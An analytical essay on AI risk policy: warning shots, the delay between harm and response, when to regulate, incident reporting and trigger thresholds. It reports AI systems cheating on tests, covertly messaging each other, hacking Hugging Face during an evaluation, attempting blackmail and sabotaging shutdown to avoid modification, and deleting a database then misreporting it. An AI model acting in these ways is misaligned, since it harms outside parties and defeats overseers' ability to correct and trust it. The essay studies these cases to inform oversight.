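AI already fails often and visibly, so people also have plenty of evidence to discuss. Yudkowsky and Soares list models that cheated on programming tasks and others that attempted blackmail in laboratory tests to avoid being modified. They describe humanity's reaction as a collective shrug, but they don't conclude that preparation is pointless. They mention that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which was largely unrelated to the attacks. Some officials had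 wanted to do this for years, and the attacks gave them an excuse. A disaster tends to help people who already have a plan, whether or not the plan is good.

### Sixty-eight days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Nobody had told them to do this, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were trying to cheat on the test by finding its answers elsewhere. They were supposed to work separately, but they had been leaving messages for one another since May.

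| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the first message |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | First unplanned message between agents | 0 |
| Late May | An internal team sees messages and forbidden internet access | About 14 |
| 5 July | Security staff open an incident after an outage | 54 |
| 9–13 July | Agents attack outside systems, including Hugging Face | 58–62 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a break-in | 65 |
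| 19 July | OpenAI's security alarm leads to an investigation | 68 |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible | 70 |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its full report | 106 |

The perception delay was 68 days from the first message, or ten days from the start of the attack. After the alarm went off, OpenAI began stopping the tests the same day, connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day and told the public the day after that. The full explanation took another five weeks. Noticing the problem therefore took up almost all of the time before the attack ended, and deciding what to do took almost none.

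About six weeks before the attack, a team at OpenAI saw the agents doing two things they were not supposed to do. The leaders who handled the outage in early July did not know about the messages or did not grasp what they meant, so they fixed the immediate fault and let the tests resume. OpenAI acknowledges that the early signs should have triggered an earlier response. Many people at the company work on AI risk, so the case strongly suggests that a warning can fail without anyone denying or hiding it.

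OpenAI already had automated monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but it had not run them on these tests. It estimates that the version in use by August would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. The company made that estimate knowing what to look for, so it may be optimistic. Even so, turning on an existing monitor is much easier than inventing one.

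Hugging Face disclosed the break-in three days before OpenAI's alarm, without OpenAI's help. Faster reporting rules would have made little difference to the 68 days. OpenAI went public two days after its alarm, and the 15-day deadline in California's SB 53, for instance, starts only when a developer discovers an incident.

### What the incident does to the arguments

The agents did something forbidden to get a test score, with no prospect of getting away with it for long. They recorded their reasons in text that staff could later read, and some considered the attack unethical and refused to join in. People who expected no visible misbehaviour from AI before a final catastrophe were wrong. The incident does not refute the narrower claim that a deceptive system would hide until it could win, because these agents were cheating rather than biding their time. A system biding its time would not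 leave such a record.

Besides telling its models to stop, OpenAI also published a report that identifies several causes, including persistence on tasks that may have been impossible and training that had rewarded similar cheating. The research groups METR and Redwood Research published their own investigation on the same day. This response is closer to NASA's inquiry than Yudkowsky and Soares would have predicted. But the findings explain what the training encouraged, not which part of the model produced the behaviour, so OpenAI can't be as sure of its repair as an engineer who has replaced a wire.

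Gwern's point holds up best. People with much the same facts about the incident drew very different conclusions. OpenAI itself called it a "warning shot". The security expert Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that the company's first announcement was obviously public relations first and an apology second. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* concluded that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what had happened. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* collected other reactions, including one from an OpenAI researcher known as Roon, who seemed shaken.

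The warning was also not very vivid, because nobody was hurt and the agents were trying to get the answers to a test. An attack that closed a hospital for a day would have been less technically impressive, but it would probably have alarmed far more people.

### What changed by December 2026?

The AI industry reacted first. Within days, executives at other companies were demanding more details, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reported that Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to build defences, and for the details of the attack so that others could study it. OpenAI's August report partly met the demand for details.

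Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI also paused some of its training, while other research and customer products continued. The pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on the newest models meant for release. The largest planned run was still on hold in late August. OpenAI now requires its reasoning monitors for tests of its stronger models. It also expects staff to halt the activity behind the most serious alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

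Two weeks is a short time even in AI, since at the current doubling time, horizons grow by only about 9 percent over that period. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign and argued that what matters is whether companies take long enough to meet a reasonable safety standard. Nothing guarantees that they will, and the same article lists several senior safety or ethics staff who had recently left OpenAI.

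OpenAI slowed work on its Astra model on 7 August, after the incident, but Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to the model's own hacking ability rather than to the incident. Astra had played no part in the attack. By mid-November, OpenAI had released a version called GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic had weakened its commitment to pause training in February, five months before the incident. Both decisions are roughly what Tan's model would predict for companies that worry about danger and about each other.

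Governments mostly talked. In September 2026 the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). If the two countries use the channel, it could shorten the perception delay between them. When Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

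The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) describes a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately until Politico published it in October. The draft would let the government block a model only after showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. If the sceptics of warning shots are right, the government may never be able to prove such a risk, or may prove it only when blocking the model no longer helps.

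On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. According to his office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Burnham will also chair a new cabinet committee on AI. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that he wants international principles to come before a British law.

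| Response | What it had changed by early December | Link to the incident |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training pause and monitoring rules | Company practice, which OpenAI can reverse | OpenAI gives the incident as the reason |
| OpenAI's slower work on Astra | The timing of one model | OpenAI gives a separate reason |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | A way for two governments to talk | Not established |
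| Bills in Congress | Nothing until one becomes law | Not established |
| Burnham's proposal | A cabinet committee and a diplomatic goal | Not established |

The governments' steps came after the incident, but so did a wave of AI-assisted cyberattacks and a run of startling AI results in mathematics. Burnham's main worry was AI that improves itself without human direction, which isn't what happened at OpenAI. The incident may well have made such proposals easier to put forward, but showing that it did would take testimony or documents from the people who wrote them.

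OpenAI's new rules fail Liu's test for a substantive response, because they bind only its staff and no court can enforce them. None of the government measures in the table clearly passes either. In Tan's terms, deploying first was about as attractive in December as it had been in June.

It is probably too early to tell whether the warning failed. On 5 December, 137 days had passed since OpenAI disclosed its role. Even responses that count as quick have taken longer. California took twelve months to act after the Setzer lawsuit, and the ozone treaty came two years after the discovery of the hole.

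### How much can one incident show?

The OpenAI incident proves that AI can do serious and visible wrong while people are still able to stop it. One case can't show whether most such failures come to light, and nobody can count the ones that didn't. This one came close to being harder to spot. If the agents had kept their messages inside the company and left Hugging Face alone, the sighting in May might have been recorded in one team's notes as a curiosity and gone no further.

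The incident was also recoverable because the agents were running on OpenAI's own servers, where staff could stop the tests and lock the model's weights away, and because the agents had obtained only limited private data. These conditions may not last. OpenAI expects models from other developers, including ones whose weights anyone can download, to reach similar abilities soon. If someone's downloaded copy began an attack like this one, a ten-day delay in noticing would be followed by a further delay in stopping it, because no single company could turn it off.

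## Is it better to act early or to wait for evidence?

Some warnings come late and others have little effect, so governments may have to decide on rules for AI before anyone can show how dangerous it is. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma. AI systems are improving quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts too early may entrench rules that don't work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. In the 2025 edition of their report, quoted in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), they added that waiting could "even make mitigation impossible" if AI suddenly becomes much more capable.

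Here, "waiting" means that a government delays regulating AI systems while companies continue to release them. The word could also mean that a company delays releasing a system, which has the opposite effect.

### The case for waiting

Lawmakers who write a rule early can use only what they know at the time. For example, the AI Act's original list of risky uses didn't clearly cover ChatGPT. The EU could still change the text because it wasn't yet law, but changing it would have been harder once companies had paid to comply.

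Early rules can also favour large firms. Suppose every AI developer has to pay $2 million a year for an audit. A company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.02 percent of it on the audit, and a company with $5 million would spend 40 percent. Legislators can exempt small firms, as California did for the main duties in SB 53, but a small firm's model could be dangerous too.

People also lose the benefits of whatever a rule prevents, and nobody notices a treatment that a company never developed. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) cites a study in which patenting of medical implants fell by 35 percent after an extension of product liability became possible. The number of useful implants may not have fallen by as much, but some patients probably went without one that would have helped them.

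Many politicians and researchers have asked for evidence before action. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects several of these calls to criticise them. Governor Newsom, for example, called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science" when he vetoed California's SB 1047. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 book that estimating the probability of disaster from AGI is meaningless, because there is no past data to check the estimates against. Weather forecasts, by contrast, can be checked against hundreds of days of weather.

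Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, is much more worried about AI than Narayanan and Kapoor are, but he sets a similar condition for strong rules. His January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* supported limited rules, starting with transparency. He thought much stronger action might become necessary, but only with clearer evidence of imminent, concrete danger, specific enough for legislators to write a rule that addresses it. The court test in Anthropic's draft bill, circulated later that year, is similar. The condition is reasonable if such evidence arrives while there is still time to act on it.

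### Is AI spreading slowly enough?

Narayanan and Kapoor think there will be time. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published in April 2025, argues that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, describes the steps: researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people choose to use the products, and finally organisations, laws and habits adapt. Each step takes time, and later ones depend on earlier ones. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors because their owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work.

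If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, ordinary feedback has a good chance of working. If the effects of AI on society doubled every five years, they would grow by about half during a three-year delay. If they doubled every 3.6 months, like METR's time horizons, they would grow about a thousandfold in the same period.

The essay says keeping AI under control does not require drastic policy interventions. It recommends that governments make reducing uncertainty a goal in its own right and prepare for catastrophes mainly by making society more resilient. A review in the law journal Jotwell points out that the argument doesn't extend to laws on harms that AI already causes, such as deepfakes.

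The data on how quickly people are adopting AI are mixed. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week and that AI had spread faster than the personal computer. More than half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than 10 percent does in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Narayanan and Kapoor argue, however, that the number of users is a poor measure of how much they rely on AI. About 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but they used it for at most a few percent of all working hours. The Danish and Yale studies, which found little or no effect on work as a whole, are also consistent with a slow transformation.

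METR's time horizons had reached 27 hours by November 2026, but this doesn't contradict the essay, which distinguishes what a model can do from what people do with it. Naam's comparison of test results with work inside OpenAI and Google supports that distinction.

The essay's argument is weakest for harms that don't depend on wide adoption. Criminals can use AI agents without going through a company's procurement process. The attack on Hugging Face came from an internal test, with no customers involved. AI companies can also adopt their own tools without waiting for the rest of the economy. If this speeds up their research, as METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests, invention could accelerate even if most offices changed slowly.

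According to a comment on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, an online forum post, Narayanan said he would revise his view considerably if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. This test doesn't specify how general the assistant has to be, so he and his critics could both think that 2026 had proved them right. He and Kapoor also refused to treat weak evidence as support for their view. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they found it strange that disappointment with GPT-5 had moved people towards their view, since they thought a single release should not change anyone's view of AI's long-run course.

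Narayanan and Kapoor's argument therefore supports waiting for evidence before acting on changes that require millions of people to reorganise their work, but it gives much less reason to wait on dangers that a few attackers, or one company's test, could cause.

### When a call for evidence is a way to stall

Casper and colleagues compare recent statements about AI with older ones about tobacco and fossil fuels. In 1965, a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990, the physicist Fred Singer called the science of global warming "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". S. J. Green, who had led research at British American Tobacco and helped its campaign to delay action, later wrote that a demand for scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay".

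These examples show that people can misuse the argument for waiting, but not that it is wrong. The US Surgeon General had concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, so the doctor was asking for evidence that already existed. For many AI risks, that kind of evidence doesn't exist yet.

A better reason for concern is that the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose, and Microsoft never published a report on why its Sydney chatbot threatened people. Lawyers advise companies to be careful about putting dangers in writing, because opposing lawyers could use the documents in court. A good track record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before it was destroyed during launch in 1986.

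Casper and colleagues also found that five of the seventeen people who signed a 2024 article calling for evidence-based AI policy had unlisted ties to companies. One of the five was Meta's vice president of AI research. A legislator reading the article would have wanted to know about these ties, though they don't refute its argument. More generally, companies have little reason to look for evidence against their own products, so a government that simply waits for evidence may learn slowly.

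### A bathtub that keeps filling

People may also wait too long because they misjudge how a stock builds up. Sterman and Booth Sweeney (2007), in *Understanding Public Complacency About Climate Change*, tested 212 MIT graduate students, three-fifths of whom had degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. The students read a short description, adapted from a summary for policymakers, of how carbon dioxide builds up in the atmosphere. Emissions add to the stock, while oceans and plants remove some of it. At the time, emissions were about twice removals.

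The students then saw a graph in which the amount of carbon dioxide rose by about 8 percent and levelled off by 2100. They had to sketch the emissions that would produce this result. The amount can level off only if emissions fall until they equal removals, but 84 percent of the students drew sketches inconsistent with that. Nearly two-thirds kept emissions above removals throughout, which is like expecting a bathtub to stop filling while more water runs in than drains out.

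*Public Understanding of Global Warming*, an earlier study by Sterman and Booth Sweeney, found that many people also expected temperatures to fall as soon as carbon dioxide did. People who believe this have little reason to act early, because they think they can reverse the damage as soon as it appears.

Later research suggests that the mistake is narrower than it looks. *Knowing how and knowing when* (Sterner, Adawi and colleagues, 2019) tested 214 people taking an online course about sustainability. Only 21 percent chose the right graph in a puzzle much like the one at MIT. But among those asked directly how inflow and outflow must compare for the level to stop rising, 54 percent were right about carbon dioxide and 70 percent about a bathtub. Most people understood the rule but didn't see that the graph puzzle required it. *Stock-flow failure can be explained by the task format* likewise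 found that most people solved such problems when researchers presented them in words.

Among participants who read an explanation, the share choosing the right graph rose only from 22 to 30 percent, which could be chance. Sterner and colleagues also hoped to learn whether people who make the mistake prefer to wait, but 93 percent of those who answered a question about climate policy wanted strong action immediately. The experiments are therefore good evidence that educated people misread a build-up, but only suggestive evidence that this leads to bad policy.

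Officials could easily make the same mistake with AI. Suppose that each month companies release 10,000 copies of an AI agent and users retire 4,000. A chart of monthly releases would be flat and might look reassuring, but the number of agents in use would grow by 6,000 a month.

### The value of keeping a choice open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that it can be worth paying to keep a choice open. Suppose a dam would earn $10 million but flood a valley forever. The valley is equally likely to be worth nothing or $18 million, and people will learn which next year. On average it is worth $9 million, so building the dam now looks slightly better than keeping the valley. But if people wait, they can build the dam only if the valley turns out to be worthless, a plan worth $14 million on average. The extra $4 million is the option value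 of waiting, so waiting is better if a year's delay costs less than that.

The reasoning applies to anything that is hard to undo. It can justify delaying the publication of a model's weights, which nobody can take back, or a law that would be hard to repeal. It also depends on people learning something while they wait, because otherwise they gain nothing by keeping the choice open.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply this idea to a technology that could spread through the whole economy. It improves faster than the old technology but may turn out to have disastrous uses, and some industries that have adopted it would then be unable to switch back. In their main case, an industry should adopt the new technology when

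$$Q_N - Q_O > \mu\lambda\eta\left(\frac{Q_O}{\rho-g_O}+\frac{(\delta-1)\,Q_N}{\rho-g_N}\right)$$

The left side is the immediate gain, the quality of the new technology minus the quality of the old. On the right, $\mu$ is the probability that a disaster is coming, $\lambda$ is the rate at which it would arrive, and $\eta$ is the probability that the industry could not switch back. The bracket is the total future loss from being unable to switch back. It depends on the damage $\delta$, measured in multiples of the industry's output, the two growth rates $g_O$ and $g_N$, and the discount rate $\rho$. If every industry could switch back, $\eta$ and the right side would both be zero, so each industry should adopt the new technology as soon as it was better.

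In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, the probability of a disaster starts at 20 percent and falls as years pass without one. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Damage ranges from one to five times an industry's output, and half of the industries using the technology cannot switch back. If the new technology raises growth from 2 to 2.6 percent a year, full adoption should take about 40 years, and by their formula no industry should adopt it for the first 18 years. If it raises growth to 3.8 percent, full adoption should take longer, almost 60 years, because the damage grows with the technology's abilities.

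Actual adoption has been far faster, with 700 million weekly users a little over three years after ChatGPT's release. In the model, companies adopt too quickly if other people bear much of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing use of the technology, or keeping it out of the industries where it could do the most harm until a disaster seems unlikely enough.

Acemoglu and Lensman's result depends heavily on their assumption that people become better informed as time passes, however few of them use the technology. They defend the assumption by saying that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread, but they accept that learning from early use could justify experiments in a few industries.

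Gans makes the opposite assumption, that harm comes to light only through use. If a harmful AI system has spread through half the economy, there is a 50 percent chance that people will discover the harm in time for their next decision. If nobody uses it, they learn nothing. Let $b$ be the benefit of full adoption in each of two periods, $d$ the damage if the system is harmful, $\mu$ the probability that it is, and $w$ the weight people give to the second period. If they can withdraw the system after the first period, full adoption is worthwhile when

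$$b-\mu d+w(1-\mu)b>0, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \mu<\frac{(1+w)\,b}{d+wb}$$

The formula in Gans's draft has a minus sign in the denominator, but his payoffs give a plus. Suppose the damage is four times the benefit and both periods count equally. If people can't learn from using the system, they should use it only when the probability of harm is below 25 percent. The threshold rises to 40 percent if they can learn, because the first period also serves as a test. If they can never withdraw the system, full adoption is worthwhile only below about 14 percent, and a partial trial only below about 29 percent.

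Each assumption fits some AI risks better than others. Gans points out that testing before release works well for drugs and physical products but less well when the effects depend on how people change their behaviour. As he would expect, OpenAI's flattering update passed its tests but caused trouble within a weekend of use. For biological weapons, learning from use would be absurd, and testing before release has already been useful. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons.

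### An early rule or a three-year wait

An example with invented numbers shows how much these assumptions matter. A government is considering a rule for a new kind of AI agent. The agent has a 10 percent chance of being harmful, in which case it does $30 billion of damage a year. An early rule would prevent the damage but cost $4 billion a year in lost benefits. If the government waits, it will take three years to notice any harm, agree on the cause and enforce a rule. If it acts early, researchers will also take three years to find out whether the agent is harmful, and the government can drop the rule if it isn't.

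Both policies lead to the same result after three years, so only the costs before then matter. The early rule costs $12 billion. Waiting costs nothing if the agent is harmless and $90 billion if it is harmful. The expected cost of waiting is $9 billion, which is less than the cost of the early rule, so the government should wait.

The table shows results under different assumptions. A lasting loss is one that the later rule can't reverse, and it occurs in the first year of harm.

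| Assumptions | Early rule | Waiting, on average | Cheaper policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $12 billion | $9 billion | Waiting |
| 20 percent chance of harm | $12 billion | $18 billion | Early rule |
| Six-year delay | $24 billion | $18 billion | Waiting |
| Damage doubles every year | $12 billion | $21 billion | Early rule |
| Damage doubles every year, one-year delay | $4 billion | $3 billion | Waiting |
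| Harm also causes a lasting loss of $100 billion | $12 billion | $19 billion | Early rule |
| The same lasting loss, but only use reveals harm | $37 billion | $19 billion | Waiting |

If the damage is the same every year, a longer delay does not change which policy causes smaller losses, because the losses from the early rule also grow if researchers need longer to reach an answer. The delay matters when the damage is growing. If the damage doubles every year, waiting causes smaller losses than the early rule when the delay is one year, but much larger losses when it is three years.

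The government should act at a lower probability of harm if the damage would be irreversible. The early rule is worthwhile above a probability of about 13 percent if the damage would be reversible, and above about 6 percent if it would not. Two officials could therefore agree that the probability is 10 percent and still disagree about the rule because only one of them thinks the damage would be reversible.

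In the last row, the early rule keeps the agent out of use, so nobody finds out whether it is harmful. If the government keeps the rule for seven more years, that will cost another $28 billion in the nine cases out of ten where the agent is harmless. This adds about $25 billion to the average cost of acting early, which makes waiting cheaper even though the damage would be permanent.

All these figures are averages, and the two economic models also judge policies by averages. A government that especially wants to avoid a catastrophe would act at lower probabilities than these.

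### Rules that produce evidence

Governments can also adopt rules that produce evidence sooner. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and his colleagues have moved towards this position. In their 2024 article, the one with unlisted company ties, they argued that governments should not adopt "highly committal policy" unless the evidence of risk meets a high standard. Casper and colleagues objected that the article's proposed next steps, such as a list of risks and a list of possible policies, were too vague for anyone to tell when they had been completed. In 2025, Bommasani and nineteen co-authors, including Narayanan, published a more specific article in *Science*, calling for policies that speed up evidence gathering, such as encouraging tests before release, requiring companies to disclose more and protecting outside researchers who study AI models.

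*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Bommasani helped to write after Newsom's veto, also argues that "carefully tailored policy" can speed up scientific understanding and so improve later policy.

Casper and colleagues start from the opposing position but reach much the same conclusion. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In food regulation, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule and requiring a nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that scientific uncertainty can be a reason to delay substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to introduce process rules sooner.

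"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" lists fifteen measures that would produce evidence, including a register of the most advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By its count, the EU had fully adopted nine of them in February 2025. Britain and the US federal government had each adopted only one, the creation of an AI institute. California's SB 53 has since introduced some of these measures at state level.

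In the invented example, suppose a duty to report incidents costs $0.5 billion a year and cuts the delay from three years to one. Over three years, the duty costs $1.5 billion, and the first year of harm costs $3 billion on average. The stronger rule that follows if the agent is harmful adds $0.8 billion on average. The total is $5.3 billion, less than either waiting or an early ban. But if the first year of harm also causes the lasting loss of $100 billion, the total rises to $15.3 billion, which is less than the $19 billion for waiting but more than the $12 billion for the early rule. Faster evidence therefore works well when people can reverse the harm, but it is only a partial solution when the harm is permanent from the start.

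Developers may object that such duties are a burden or a first step towards stricter rules. Casper and colleagues reply that the largest companies have already promised to do some of the most demanding things on their list, such as assessing risks. They add that if the resulting evidence leads a legislature to go further, evidence-based policy is working as intended.

A duty to produce information may not produce useful evidence. Japan's breach reports, for instance, left the role of AI unclear. Even when evidence is good, people can still disagree about whether it is good enough. Amodei's condition for stronger rules doesn't specify which test results or how many incidents would meet it.

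## What shortens the delays or makes them less dangerous?

Evidence that arrives sooner shortens the perception delay. Governments can also decide faster, prepare their powers before they need them, slow the growth of the problem, or limit the harm caused by responding late. The growth factor $2^{T/d}$, where $T$ is the delay and $d$ is the doubling time, gives a rough estimate of how much each helps. With a two-year delay and a doubling time of 3.6 months, a problem grows about 100-fold before the response takes effect. Cutting six months from any step in the delay reduces that to 32-fold. Slowing the growth so that the problem doubles every 7.2 months reduces it to about 10-fold, the same as halving the delay. If society learns to tolerate twice as much of the problem, it can start responding 3.6 months later.

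### Incident and deployment reports

Several governments now set deadlines for reporting AI incidents. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares them. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models allows two days if an incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, allows 72 hours.

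These short deadlines apply only if the event counts as an incident. Gomez and colleagues point out that SB 53 treats the theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The developer may see the theft but not what the thief does next. Developers also have the least reason to report a danger, though they are usually the first to see it.

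Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes that developers write a "national security case" before releasing a model. This would be a chain of claims, with evidence, that the model is safe enough. Any event that weakens one of those claims would count as an incident. For example, a developer might claim that its model can't help an engineer without security training break into a realistic computer system. If the model then helps such an engineer do so, the developer would have to tell the government within 24 hours, even if nobody was harmed. The government could then investigate and order all relevant developers to fix the same weakness.

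Ortega defends the scheme by comparing it with US rules for aviation, nuclear power and dangerous pathogens, so there is no direct evidence yet that it works for AI. A developer could avoid reports by making few or vague claims, unless someone checks the case before release. The scheme also covers only models that the public can use, so it would have missed OpenAI's test agents in July 2026.

Incident reports also miss changes that have no particular date, such as robots gradually taking over part of a warehouse job. Liu proposes that large employers and their suppliers regularly report which systems they use, where, for which tasks and for how many hours, along with the hours people still spend on those tasks. The shift would then show up in the reports before it affected employment statistics. Because companies might describe tasks misleadingly, Liu recommends outside checks. He also recommends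 lighter reporting requirements for small trials and suggests testing the idea in a few industries first.

### Seven signs of losing control

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, borrow a method that American intelligence agencies developed during the Cold War. Analysts first list indicators, the things an enemy would probably do before attacking, such as massing equipment. They then look for indications, meaning evidence that one of these things is happening. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, published their list for AI in February 2026. It has seven indicators:

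- scheming, or secretly pursuing other goals while appearing to cooperate
- manipulating people, especially vulnerable ones
- deception
- resisting shutdown or correction
- acquiring resources without permission
- pursuing a goal that matched the intended one only during training
- drifting away from safe behaviour over time

Researchers have already seen all seven, mostly in experiments. In one set of trials, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism 79 times out of 100. Clearer instructions reduced the sabotage but did not stop it in every model.

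The think tank's warning levels, which run from 0 to 5, are also harder to use. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use. The conditions for Level 4 include widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, deliberate concealment and measurable harm. In 2025, an AI coding assistant deleted a live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records and falsely claimed that nobody could undo the deletion. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues call the event isolated, which suggests Level 2. But they also find three indicators and concealment in it, and losing a database is measurable harm, so the event would qualify for Level 4 if any one condition is enough.

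The paper takes no position on the current level and acknowledges that dangerous systems may already be in wide use by Level 4. The levels could help people notice a problem sooner, but don't commit anyone to a particular action.

### Triggers

To set a trigger, people agree in advance on a measurable condition and on what will happen if it is met, while nobody yet knows whom the response will hurt. In Liu's warehouse example, an official review starts if robots' operating hours rise by more than 20 percent within a year while workers' hours on the same tasks fall by more than 10 percent. The review could lead to advance notice for workers or retraining partly paid for by the company.

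Liu made up these percentages to illustrate the idea. A trigger like this can easily miss a slow change. A company that cut workers' hours by 9 percent every year would never set it off, although hours would be down by about a quarter after three years.

AI companies have triggers of their own, usually called frontier safety policies. A company promises to test its models for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons, and to add safeguards if a model crosses a threshold. California and New York now require large developers to publish and follow such policies. Companies that follow the EU's code define at least one risk level that no current model has reached, so they have to plan for it. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar voluntary framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, with "yellow lines" for early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable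 risks.

### Ten incidents, eight criteria

The eight criteria that Gomez and colleagues applied to ten incidents serve as triggers and are checked in sequence. An incident must first involve AI as a cause and fall within the scope of the rules. Some dangers, such as a developer losing control of a model, then go directly to the highest level. For the rest, the remaining criteria cover links to earlier incidents, the kind and severity of harm, spread across borders, permanent damage and near misses.

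For each case, the team asked whether the criteria would have raised an alarm, at which gate, and based on what evidence available at the time. They then varied details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the answer changed.

| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate to other countries | State-sponsored espionage using Claude; sexual deepfakes made with Grok; psychological harm from chatbots; a Russian influence campaign; Russian propaganda planted in AI training data |
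| Alert, by sharing information | An exposed database on a platform for AI agents; a coding agent that publicly targeted a programmer who had rejected its work |
| Discard | An alleged plot to use the poison ricin; military targeting systems; a school shooting |

The criteria worked best for sudden, severe events with a clear cause. Grok's users made about 6,700 deepfakes an hour at the peak, but no single image was severe enough to escalate. The team had to group the images together, as it did with the harm from chatbots. The team excluded the ricin plot because nobody had confirmed that AI played a part.

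The school shooting is the most debatable exclusion. The criteria rule it out because the AI did not cause it. But OpenAI allegedly did not alert the authorities after its systems flagged the attacker's violent conversations, and many people would want a company's failure to pass on such a warning to trigger some kind of alert.

The test is better evidence of where such criteria fail than of how well they work. Ten incidents are too few to estimate how often the criteria fail. The same team also designed the criteria, chose the incidents and judged the results, and somebody had already noticed every incident.

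One weakness of triggers is that some harm, such as distress among chatbot users, never stops. A trigger that responded to any amount of it would stay on permanently, and people would learn to ignore it. Gomez and colleagues propose copying banks, which accept a normal level of fraud and investigate when losses rise above it. If 0.07 percent of users normally show signs of psychosis or mania, the trigger might be set at 0.1 percent. Companies would first have to agree on what to count. The method also assumes that today's level of harm is acceptable, which may be wrong.

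### False alarms and missed alarms

Any trigger needs a threshold, and lowering it means fewer missed dangers but more false alarms. Suppose an agency tests 1,000 AI systems a year, 10 of which are dangerous. A low threshold catches 9 of the 10 but also flags 99 harmless systems, while a high threshold catches 6 and flags 10 harmless ones. Each false alarm halts a useful product and costs $10 million.

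| Threshold | False alarms | Missed dangers | Total cost if each miss costs $500 million | Total cost if each miss costs $200 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99 | 1 | $1.49 billion | $1.19 billion |
| High | 10 | 4 | $2.1 billion | $0.9 billion |

The low threshold is better if a missed danger costs more than about $300 million, but 11 of every 12 alarms it triggers are false. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, warns that false alarms damage a policy's credibility and create pressure to relax it, while harm from missed dangers builds up unseen.

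A milder first response makes it easier to choose a threshold. If an alarm led to a $1 million inspection instead of a halt, the low threshold would be cheaper in both columns. The agency could then halt only the systems that fail inspection, although inspections add to the response delay.

### Who can move the threshold?

A company that sets its own threshold can also move it. In February 2026, for instance, Anthropic weakened its commitment to pause training. A company has the strongest reason to loosen a threshold when a valuable new model is about to cross it. A change may be justified, since the first threshold was probably a guess, but outsiders can't easily tell a correction from an excuse. One partial safeguard would be to apply a looser threshold only to models whose training hasn't begun when the threshold changes.

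Some policies also depend on what rivals do. Mengesha notes that Anthropic's policy allows it to lower its safeguards if another company crosses a dangerous threshold without such safeguards. That may be sensible for one company, because holding back alone might achieve little. But if every company had such a clause, one careless developer could free all the others to lower their safeguards.

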